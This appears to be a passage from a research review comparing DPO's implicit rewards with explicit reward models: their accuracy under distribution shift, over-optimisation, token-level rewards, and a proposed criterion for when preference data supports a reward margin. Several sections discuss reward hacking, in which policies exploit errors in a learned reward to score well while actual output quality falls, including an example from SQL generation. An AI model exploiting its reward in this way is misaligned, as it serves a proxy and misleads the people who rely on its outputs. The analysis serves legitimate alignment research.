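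The results for individual datasets include some exceptions. When Gemma-2B trained on the Arena conversations, its implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another collection of chat responses. When it trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was about 5 points less accurate on both Nectar and Arena. The training set can therefore change which reward is more accurate on the same test.

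### New wording or a new subject

In 2025, Razin and colleagues sorted distribution shifts by whether the wording or the subject changes. Their token-level analysis predicts that an implicit reward should generalise less well than an explicit one to new wording, but gives no reason to expect the same for a new subject. They trained both kinds of reward from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one set and 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, for the other.

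To change only the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test set responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning. To test other subjects, they used RewardMATH and the mathematics and code sections of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
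|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
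| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Among the rewards trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward averaged 66.5% on the reworded and translated responses, against 60.2% for the implicit one. On the new subjects, the implicit reward scored higher, at 72.0% against 62.1%.

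Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. In the chat experiments, however, the implicit reward didn't lose more accuracy than the explicit one. Paraphrasing lowered both rewards' accuracy by between 6 and 7 points. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. The implicit reward scored lower on the altered responses because it had already scored lower on the unaltered ones. Razin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to wording too, since a new test response resembles the training responses in meaning but uses different words. This explanation is reasonable, but the chat results alone don't establish it.

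The mathematics experiments give much stronger support. After training on RewardMATH, both rewards were about 97% accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On the mathematics section of RewardBench, the explicit reward reached 98.8%, while the implicit reward fell almost to chance. Razin and colleagues class the shift between datasets as a change in wording because the subject stays the same. But the test solutions come from another benchmark, so they may differ in more than wording.

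The reward based on the probability of the word "Yes" scored 91.8% on the same test, so the implicit reward's failure can't be due simply to its use of token probabilities. On UltraFeedback, an explicit reward that averaged the representations at all positions in the response behaved much like the standard explicit reward, which uses only the last position. The implicit reward is therefore unlikely to do worse because it draws on the middle of a response.

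The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects varies more than the averages suggest. After training on UltraFeedback, it led by 22 points on one mathematics test and was level on the other, so its lead can't come from a general ability to judge mathematics. It led on code after both kinds of training. When trained on mathematics and tested on chat, both rewards were slightly below chance.

Each test set also had only 200 pairs, so an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of pairs. The standard deviations that Razin and colleagues report don't include this error, because they reflect different random seeds. The gap of 2.9 points on the French responses could easily be noise, but the gaps of 22 and 47 points on the mathematics section of RewardBench could not.

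### How the two comparisons fit together

Most of the datasets that Lin and colleagues used contain general questions and conversations, so moving from one to another often changes which models wrote the responses more than it changes the subject. In the later study's terms, many of these shifts are therefore closer to new wording than to a new domain. The explicit reward tends to do better on new wording in both studies.

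The studies differ more on familiar data. Lin and colleagues found almost no gap within a dataset, whereas Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. A likely reason is that Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues. With more training data, more of the wording in a test response will have appeared in training, which should help a reward that depends on particular tokens. Lin and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the number of training passes separately for each kind of reward, to maximise accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Neither study varied only the size of the training set, so the explanation based on size is still a conjecture.

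The results on new subjects conflict more directly. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B rewards on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which consists of the mathematics and code problems that Razin and colleagues later sampled.

| Training data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was 11 points ahead here, whereas in the 2025 experiments the implicit reward was ahead on both mathematics and code. Training set size may again explain the difference. With 2,000 training pairs, the explicit reward was about as accurate as chance on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, so it was easy to beat. An implicit reward can do better than an explicit one on a new subject, but whether it does seems to depend on the training data. Razin and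 colleagues leave open whether implicit rewards are consistently better under some distribution shifts.

### When the prompt decides which response is better

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether a reward responds to what the user asked for. The paper evaluates 24 reward models, including two trained with DPO. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses written to differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. Every response comes with prompts that it fits better than the other three do. In one item, a user preparing legal documents asks for a precise definition of armed robbery, while another wants to explain the crime to teenagers at a workshop.

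Every prompt has the same four candidate responses, and each response is the correct choice equally often. A reward that ignored the prompt, for example by always favouring the longest response, would therefore do no better than chance, ranking exactly 50% of pairs correctly and picking the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|
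| Tulu-3-8B-DPO (implicit) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM (explicit) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit) | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The implicit reward did only a little better than a reward that ignores the prompt. The other DPO model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, did slightly worse, ranking 54.5% of pairs correctly. Even the best explicit model failed to pick the right response in about half of the items, so adapting to stated preferences is hard for reward models in general.

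One possible reason for the low scores is that the implicit reward, by its formula, measures only what DPO changed. If the reference model already gives a formal answer a higher probability after a formal request, dividing by the reference probability removes that preference from the score. The policy may then write in the requested style even though its implicit reward barely favours it. Zhou and Li did not test this explanation. They also compared models that others had released, so the gap between the two Tulu models may partly reflect differences in training. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, though not the original questions they were based on, so the ranking could differ on text by human users.

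### What ranking accuracy leaves out

The test pairs in all these studies are answers to prompts, written by a person or a language model, so they cover only a tiny and unusually sensible part of the possible responses. DPO can raise the probability of text that nobody would think to include in a test set, and high accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence about the rewards given to such text.

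Some of the test data may also lie close to the training data. Lin and colleagues treated Nectar as out of distribution, but it takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two of their three training sets. In their study, "out of distribution" means that the pairs come from another dataset, and in the study by Razin and colleagues it means another dataset or a rewritten response. Neither definition measures how far a response is from the nearest training example, so the results can't show how accuracy declines with distance from the data. The response-shift test comes closest to the situation in which extrapolation matters most, because one of the two Llama models had been through several rounds of DPO, but the test didn't measure that model's implicit reward.

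Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so it counts a lead of 0.01 for the worse response (an implied preference of 50.2%) and a lead of 5 (99.3%) as the same error. If the margin were a useful measure of confidence, it would be smaller on unfamiliar responses, where mistakes are more common, but accuracy doesn't measure whether it is.

Razin and colleagues report the average size of the margins divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in each test set. For implicit rewards trained on RewardMATH, this normalised margin was 1.38 on RewardMATH and 0.70 on UltraFeedback, where the rankings were no better than chance. The division makes explicit and implicit rewards comparable despite their different scales, but readers can't tell from the results whether the original margins shrank.

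A policy with a more accurate implicit reward is not necessarily a better policy. Rafailov and colleagues compared the accuracy of implicit rewards with how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but it arose because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. They measured accuracy on existing pairs of responses, whereas GPT-4 judged summaries that the policies generated themselves.

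## Does the trained model act on its extrapolated reward?

In one sense the trained model always acts on its extrapolated reward, because the implicit reward only restates how far training has raised or lowered each response's probability. At β = 0.1, an unsupported reward of 0.2 means that a response is about seven times as likely as it was under the reference model. A single response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would still almost never appear. The model's writing suffers only if responses with unsupported rewards together make up a noticeable share of its output, so researchers have to look for the harm in text that the model generates.

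### Quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation is a fall in true quality as training pushes a policy further towards a learned reward. It was already a known problem with explicit reward models when Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained them for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs at seven values of β. At four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training, the models summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

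Under all three losses, the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence from the reference model increases. In most runs with a loose constraint (a small β), the win rate peaked within the first quarter of the pass and then fell while the divergence kept growing. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, whereas the largest declined little or not at all under IPO. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised Gemma2-2B on Anthropic-HH, so the pattern extends beyond Pythia and summarisation.

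Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on explicit reward models,

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the β in the DPO loss. R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The results therefore support a hump, but not this particular equation for it. Nor does a similar curve prove that direct methods and explicit reward models fail for the same reason.

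A developer can't use the accuracy of the implicit reward to find the peak and stop training there, because that accuracy had almost no correlation with the win rate. The training loss was no better a guide.

### Overfitting or extrapolation?

The decline could be ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training pairs and gets worse at judging new pairs from the same source. The early peak is some evidence against this, because the models had not yet seen most of the pairs. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate of its own responses against the reference model's peaked and then fell, while its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs from the dataset kept improving.

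Another possibility is that GPT-4's judgements differ from those of the people who labelled the pairs. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by using one "golden" reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts. With β at 0.01, DPO and most of the regularised variants still over-optimised, and performance peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data.

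Database queries can be scored without relying on a judge's taste, because a query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On Bird, a difficult benchmark for this task, DPO lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models when the models always chose the most likely token.

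Liu and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more closely. Its accuracy rose and then fell during DPO, while the average implicit reward of the queries it generated kept rising. The share of queries that would not run increased from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one broken query, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data had an exceptionally high reward. This is direct evidence of a harmful extrapolated reward, but it is a single example.

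On the policy's own outputs, the average implicit reward equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it grows as the policy moves away from that model and would have risen even if every query had improved. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits errors in the reward to score well without doing the task well, but the rise is much weaker evidence of this than it looks. The fall in accuracy is the evidence against DPO here.

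The same study also shows that DPO's effect depends heavily on the training responses. When GPT-4o-mini added step-by-step reasoning to the answers, DPO improved all ten models, and the share of Qwen's queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. Reasoning written by a much weaker model helped too, so the benefit does not seem to come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

Together, these results make overfitting to the training pairs an unlikely main cause. They fit extrapolation well, but they are also consistent with a reward that relies on a crude feature of good responses and becomes harmful when the policy exaggerates that feature. Length is the obvious candidate, but the hump remained when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length. A more direct test would check, response by response, whether quality falls most where the implicit reward is most inflated.

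### Why β does not hold the policy back

Nguyen and colleagues explain why β stops restraining the policy once it has moved away from the reference model. They expand the loss around a margin of zero, where training starts. The first-order term pushes the margin up, and the only restraint in the expansion is the second-order term, which penalises the squared difference between the log-ratios of the two responses.

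If both responses were sampled from the current policy, the gradient of this penalty would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, as intended. But DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset. For pairs sampled from the reference model, the average penalty measures only how much the log-ratios vary among that model's typical responses. If a policy moves 90% of its probability to a text with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and every other response falls to a tenth of its former probability, the KL divergence is very large, about 83. Yet the penalty is practically zero, because the reference model's typical responses all have the same log-ratio.

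Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients in a toy problem with four responses. The directions nearly agreed when β was large. As β shrank towards 0.05 and the policy moved further away, the agreement fell quickly and could turn negative, in which case reducing the penalty would have increased the KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, which works token by token. Let q(v) be the reward still to come if the model writes token v next. The value of the text so far is then

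V = β log Σ π_ref(v) · exp(q(v)/β), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary,

including tokens that never follow this text in the data. Suppose one such token has a reference probability of 1% and a mistaken q of 1, while q is 0 for all the others. V is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. When β is small, a single overrated continuation can therefore inflate the value of everything that leads up to it.

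This problem also arises in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and has to estimate the value of actions outside that set. The comparison with DPO is only loose because DPO never computes V during training. The equation describes how the trained policy's token probabilities are related, and the idea that errors spread through it is an interpretation.

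### A penalty on freshly written responses

Xu and colleagues tested how much the two-stage method gains from applying its KL penalty to newly generated text. Their synthetic task had eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one best response for each prompt. They used small networks as the policy and reward model, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs.

DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. At β = 0.1, this increase would correspond to an implicit reward of only 0.07, about as small as those behind Llama's lost refusals. The explicit reward model also made errors on uncovered responses, but PPO still kept their probabilities low and found the best responses. Xu and colleagues credit this to the KL penalty. The penalty doesn't correct the reward, so a large enough error would still outweigh it.

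The larger experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, the preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that differ from the responses in SafeRLHF. Two published evaluation models that were not used in training scored the results.

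| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

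Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to the mismatch between what the starting model writes and what the preference data contains. Fine-tuning on the safe responses reduced the mismatch and raised the safety rate by 16 points, but it also taught the model directly to give safe answers, which may account for some of the gain. The result in the next row, from leaving out pairs of two unsafe responses, also has a simpler explanation. The chosen response in such a pair is itself unsafe, so leaving the pair out removes a bad example, whatever the model does on responses outside the data. Iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses and an explicit reward model labels them, matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful.

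DPO did the most harm in competitive programming. On CodeContest, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments of code. Each figure allows 1,000 attempts per problem, ten of which are run on the hidden tests. This isn't a fair comparison between implicit and explicit rewards, because PPO's reward came from actually running the code, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

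PPO also needed careful tuning. With a small batch size and without two other refinements, it cut the share of introductory problems solved on APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. The reward was again the true test result, so extrapolation of a learned reward can't explain that drop. Some of the damage people blame on extrapolation in DPO may likewise come from unstable training.

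He and colleagues made a closer comparison on HH-RLHF, using a learned reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each response against others to the same prompt. Reward and win rate rose together over the whole range they measured, without the decline they saw under DPO. At the same small KL divergence, though, DPO had the higher win rate. In a wider sweep, methods that relied on an explicit reward model eventually produced policies that ranked held-out human-labelled pairs worse than chance. He and colleagues regard this as a sign that these policies had exploited the reward model's errors.

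### Training on the model's own reward

Developers also use DPO's implicit reward after training to judge new responses, so they don't have to train a separate reward model. The trained policy generates these responses, which may differ greatly from those in the original preference data.

Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in this role. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and then ran two further rounds on new prompts. In each round they sampled responses from the model, labelled them using a reward, and continued DPO on the resulting pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

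| Reward that labelled the new responses | Before DPO | First DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Labelling with the implicit reward raised the first DPO model's win rate by about one percentage point, whereas labelling with the explicit reward raised it by almost four. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each of the later win rates has a standard error of about one point, and the final gap of 2.7 points is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap is consistent with the lower accuracy of implicit rewards on other datasets.

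He and colleagues got better results by continuing to train on human labels at the same time. Their method, Ultra-DPO, adds a second term to the DPO loss. The policy writes several responses to each prompt and receives its own implicit reward for them, computed with a constant β₁, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, with a constant β₂. Reward and penalty are multiples of the same log-ratio, and the gradient of the added term, which training follows uphill, is proportional to

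(β₁ − β₂) · ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The added term therefore provides no new information about quality. If β₁ is larger than β₂, it pushes the policy further from the reference model. If the implicit reward were frozen and the policy found the exact optimum of this term alone, each response's probability ratio to the reference model would be raised to the power β₁/β₂, before rescaling. With β₂ at half of β₁, a response that DPO had made ten times as likely would become a hundred times as likely, again before rescaling. As β₂ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest implicit reward, whether or not the training data support that reward.

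The experiments are consistent with this account. With β₁ fixed at 0.05, lowering β₂ raised the win rate at first, but as β₂ came close to zero, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell. At a good setting, Ultra-DPO's responses beat those of the fine-tuned starting model in 87.8% of GPT-5.2's judgements on HH-RLHF, compared with 84.3% for DPO and 81.6% for GRPO with an explicit reward model.

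Exaggerating what DPO had learned improved the model up to a point, so the implicit reward must have been a useful guide to many responses outside the dataset. The human labels probably matter here because they keep correcting the reward while the policy acts on it, whereas no human labels did so in the later rounds of Lin and colleagues' procedure. However, the studies also differ in model size and data, and He and colleagues warn that their method can't make up for overly sparse or unrepresentative preference data.

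### Scores for single tokens

Implicit process rewards extend this reuse to scores for single tokens or steps, which labels on complete responses leave undetermined. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model defines five million token scores along a 100-token response. A label on the response bears directly only on the sum of the 100 scores for the tokens it contains. The other scores are for tokens the model could have written instead.

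*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* responds by training the score of every partial solution, or prefix, as well as that of the whole. For the first t tokens, the score is the average

v(t) = (β/t) · Σ log [π(yᵢ | text so far) / π_ref(yᵢ | text so far)], summed over tokens 1 to t.

The training data are solutions to mathematics problems, which a checker has marked correct or incorrect. The loss raises v at every position of a correct solution and lowers it at every position of an incorrect one. Failed solutions can still contain correct steps, and a sound opening appears in both kinds of solution, so its score settles in between. With enough unfiltered samples, σ(v) would approach the share of continuations that end correctly. If that share drops from 60% to 10% after a mistake, v drops from 0.41 to −2.20. Actual training uses one correct and one incorrect solution per problem and enforces a minimum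 gap between their scores, so the scores rank prefixes but are not calibrated probabilities.

The method credits each token with the change in the running total, t · v(t). If v stays at 0.41 from one token to the next, the new token still receives a credit of 0.41, even though it has not changed the chance of success. The paper acknowledges that this credit is not a difference in probability and calls it a local shaping signal.

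The paper tested the scores on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in solutions whose format differs from the training data. It then used the scores plus a checker's verdict on the final answer as the reward in GRPO training. The last two columns of the table show average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after that training.

| Source of token scores | Locating errors (F₁), Qwen3-0.6B | Locating errors (F₁), Qwen3-8B | Accuracy after GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy after GRPO, Qwen3-8B |
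|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checker only) | n/a | n/a | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 14.0% | 34.3% |
| Prefix values | 39.1 | 45.6 | 16.3% | 36.3% |

Training on prefixes helped the small model most. For choosing the best of several complete solutions, which only requires a score for each whole solution, its advantage over DPO was under two points for Qwen3-0.6B and almost nothing for Qwen3-8B. This would be expected if DPO's weakness is in how it divides the reward among the parts of a solution. The token scores from DPO had no consistent effect on the trained policy. They raised accuracy in two of the four models tested and lowered it in the other two, by one point at most.

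Another experiment also rewarded likely tokens that the model had not written. Even prefix values are an extrapolation for these tokens, because the training labels cover only prefixes that occur in sampled solutions. The paper warns that updating on so many unreliable scores could amplify their errors. But Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy barely changed with DPO's scores, from 14.0% to 14.1%, and rose from 16.3% to 16.7% with prefix values. The method ignored tokens below a minimum probability and kept the checker's verdict on the final answer in the reward, which may have limited the damage.

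## Does the line between supported and extrapolated confidence survive without a separate reward model?

An explicit reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so researchers can recognise over-optimisation when the score rises as response quality falls. DPO has no such fixed score. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO and related methods, even though they found a similar decline in quality. The distinction between supported and extrapolated confidence might also be poorly defined for DPO, since it seems to need a reward separate from the policy.

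### A policy cannot exploit its own reward

The case against the distinction rests on the lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The proof takes one line. The best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and inserting the implicit reward gives

π_ref · exp(r̂/β) = π_ref · (π / π_ref) = π.

These values already sum to one, so the best policy for r̂ is π itself. If some other policy π′ trained on the same reward, its value on that objective would be

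average of r̂ over the responses of π′ − β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π′ ‖ π).

This is zero for π and negative for every other policy. A policy scores zero under its own reward whether it writes excellent answers or gibberish.

The lemma doesn't assume that DPO produced the policy. If someone fine-tunes a language model on sonnets, the log-ratio between the new model and the old one is a reward for which the new model is exactly optimal, even though nobody has expressed a preference for sonnets. On this view, the implicit reward is just another way of writing the policy. Training may have made a response too likely, but there is no separate estimate of its quality that could be overconfident.

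*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats the close tie between reward and policy as an advantage, because DPO's implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training, whereas explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift. By the lemma, every policy has this alignment with its implicit reward. It rules out a mismatch between the two, but the reward can still differ from what raters prefer, which is the problem with extrapolation.

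### Support depends on the data

The implicit reward does more than restate the policy, because its margins are predictions about raters that new labels can show to be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO does not remove reward modelling altogether. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO models as one of three families of reward model, alongside networks with a scoring layer and language models that generate a verdict. It computes confidence for all three as σ of the difference between two rewards. Whether the labels determine that difference is a question about the data, and it has the same meaning for each family.

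A fixed proxy is also easy to recover. Suppose developers save a DPO policy π₁ and continue training until they have a different policy π₂. Under the frozen implicit reward of π₁, the responses of π₂ have an average score of

β · [KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)].

This score can fall below zero, unlike a policy's average score under its own reward. If developers train π₂ to maximise the frozen reward, it can exploit that reward's errors in the ordinary sense. Developers create this situation whenever they use a trained DPO model to label new responses. DPO lacks a reward that stays fixed during its own training.

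The score of a separate reward model also does not show where its evidence ends. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that tests on a fixed dataset cannot always reveal whether correcting a reward will improve the optimised policy or make it worse. In its example, each response has three numerical features. True quality is the third feature, but the reward adds up all three, so a developer removes the first from the reward. The theorem compares reference models that differ only in how these features are correlated. If the first and third features have a correlation of −0.5 in the reference model's responses, the correction raises the true quality of the optimised policy by 0.5/β. If the correlation is +0.5, it lowers quality by the same amount. Every score on the test data is identical in the two cases, even for a tester who knows the true reward. The paper extends the theorem to DPO's implicit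 rewards, provided that the developer edits the reward in the same way and the tests ignore constants added per prompt.

An experiment in the same paper shows a similar effect with an explicit reward model. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a published reward model and a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Although the researchers could inspect and edit this reward, they still had to examine what the policy wrote to find the damage.

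### Agreement between models that fit equally well

The papers discussed so far do not offer a common test of whether the data supports a particular margin. A workable criterion, proposed here, is that a margin is supported if all models that fit the preference data about equally well agree on it. Applying this criterion requires choosing which models to consider and how much worse a model may fit than the best one.

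The free table gives every response its own adjustable probability. We admit every version of this table whose total log-likelihood is within 2 of the best possible value, a limit similar to the 1.92 used in a conventional 95% confidence interval for one quantity. If the two responses appear in no other comparison, the admitted tables have the following margins.

| Labels for the pair | Margin with the lowest DPO loss | Margins of the admitted tables |
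|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, split 75 to 25 | 1.10 | 0.65 to 1.58 |
| 100 labels, all for the same response | infinite | 3.90 to infinity |
| 1 label | infinite | −1.85 to infinity |
| No labels | undetermined | minus infinity to infinity |

The criterion deals well with the inflated margins of single-label pairs. A trained DPO model might give a margin of 6 both to a pair with one label and to a pair with a hundred unanimous labels. Under the criterion, the hundred labels support a margin of at least 3.90, but no specific value above that. The single label doesn't determine the sign of the margin, because a model that gives the labelled response only a 14% chance of winning is still within the tolerance.

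The result depends on the tolerance, and real training runs differ in total log-likelihood by much more than 2. With 60,000 pairs, a difference of only 0.001 in average loss amounts to a difference of 60 in total log-likelihood. A tolerance of 60 would let a pair with a single label have a margin as low as about −60. Shared parameters, however, can restrict the margin. If a thousand similar pairs are labelled in the same direction, a network may be unable to fit them while reversing the pair in question. That pair's margin can then have support even if the pair has only one label, or none.

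The criterion requires agreement among all models that fit the labels. Ten training runs from the same starting model may barely change the probability of an unseen response, and so all give it an implicit reward near zero. This agreement comes from the shared starting point, since other models with a very different reward for that response would fit the labels equally well. No one can list every model that fits, so comparing a handful of trained ones (an ensemble) only approximates this test.

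Errors that all the models share are a harder problem. In the one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues, every well-fitting policy gives the best of the three responses a low reward, so the margin meets the criterion for support even though it is wrong. Agreement between models shows that the data and the chosen class of models together determine an answer, but the class may exclude the correct one.

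In the yes-and-no experiment by Razin and colleagues, whether the margins count as supported depends on which class of models is compared. Someone who compared only the implicit rewards would have found near-perfect agreement on the wrong answer and called the margins supported. The explicit reward models fitted the same pairs equally well but ordered the reworded responses the other way round, so the labels alone did not determine the order. A useful class therefore has to include different ways of computing a reward. The definition of support doesn't require a separate reward model, but one is valuable as a check.

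Bad labels also produce errors that models share. If raters consistently prefer flattering answers, every model that fits their labels will reward flattery. That reward will correctly count as supported under the criterion, which measures whether the data supports a prediction about raters, not whether a response is true.

Agreement between models also differs from the stability of a single model's confidence. Zang and colleagues test whether a reward model's confidence falls systematically when pairs are altered, for example with typing errors in the prompt or a different style in the response, and count a large enough fall as a weakness. That is sensible if the alteration should make no difference to raters. But a model whose confidence reflected its evidence should become less confident on text unlike its training data, and one that stayed at 99% would pass their test whether or not it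 had any evidence.

### What an outsider needs to recover the reward

This analysis depends on computing the implicit reward, which requires the reference model and β as well as the policy. Developers often release only the final model, and a substitute reference can easily reverse a ranking. In the two-response example from the beginning, A led by 0.7. If a substitute reference gave A a log-probability of −32 instead of −40, and B the same −20, B would lead by 0.1. If A were 40 tokens long, that would be a change of only 0.2 per token in its reference log-probability.

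The lemma doesn't help detect a wrong reference, because the policy is exactly optimal for the reward computed with either reference. If the training labels are public, they provide a partial check, since most training pairs should have positive margins under the correct reference. When the model that generated the preference data was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a new reference on the chosen responses before running DPO. This gives training a reasonable starting point, but anyone who examines the result later still needs the reference used in training. A wrong value of β is less damaging because it multiplies all margins by the same factor, which leaves every ranking intact. For example, an implied preference of 73% at β = 0.1 becomes 62% at β = 0.05.

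Even with the right reference, the labels identify only reward differences between responses to the same prompt, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) prove that two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. DPO fixes the level by requiring that Σ π_ref · exp(r̂/β) equal one for each prompt. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model can write two responses, each with probability 0.5. An explicit reward that scores them 5 and 4 and one that scores them 1 and 0 both correspond to implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62.

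A developer therefore can't use the implicit reward to conclude that all the answers to a prompt are poor, or to set a single threshold for bad responses across prompts. An explicit reward model does give different reward levels for different prompts, but comparisons within prompts don't determine those levels either, so less is lost by not having one than it might seem. The agreement criterion avoids the problem because it applies only to margins.

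Later training stages cause a more serious loss. If reinforcement learning follows DPO, the log-ratio between the final model and the original reference is a sum of two parts:

β log (π_final / π_ref) = β log (π_DPO / π_ref) + β log (π_final / π_DPO).

Preference labels inform only the first part. If the reinforcement learning stage had a reward R₂ and a KL coefficient β₂, and reached its exact optimum, the second part would equal (β/β₂) · R₂ minus a constant for each prompt. With β at 0.1 and β₂ at 0.01, a checker that awards one point for a correct answer would add 10 to the margin between a correct and an incorrect response, far more than a DPO margin of 1. Real training seldom reaches this optimum, so the example only indicates the possible scale. Anyone with the intermediate DPO model can subtract the second part, but the two parts can't be separated using only the final model and the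 original reference.

### Rewards without a reference

Some methods leave out the reference model altogether. SimPO, a widely used example, defines the reward of a response as

(β / length of y) · log π(y|x).

SimPO's reward is the response's log-likelihood, corrected for length. After training, responses A and B had log-probabilities of −35 and −22. If both are 30 tokens long, SimPO ranks B higher, although DPO's implicit reward favours A. If A has 40 tokens and B has 20, the averages are −0.875 and −1.1 per token, and SimPO ranks A higher.

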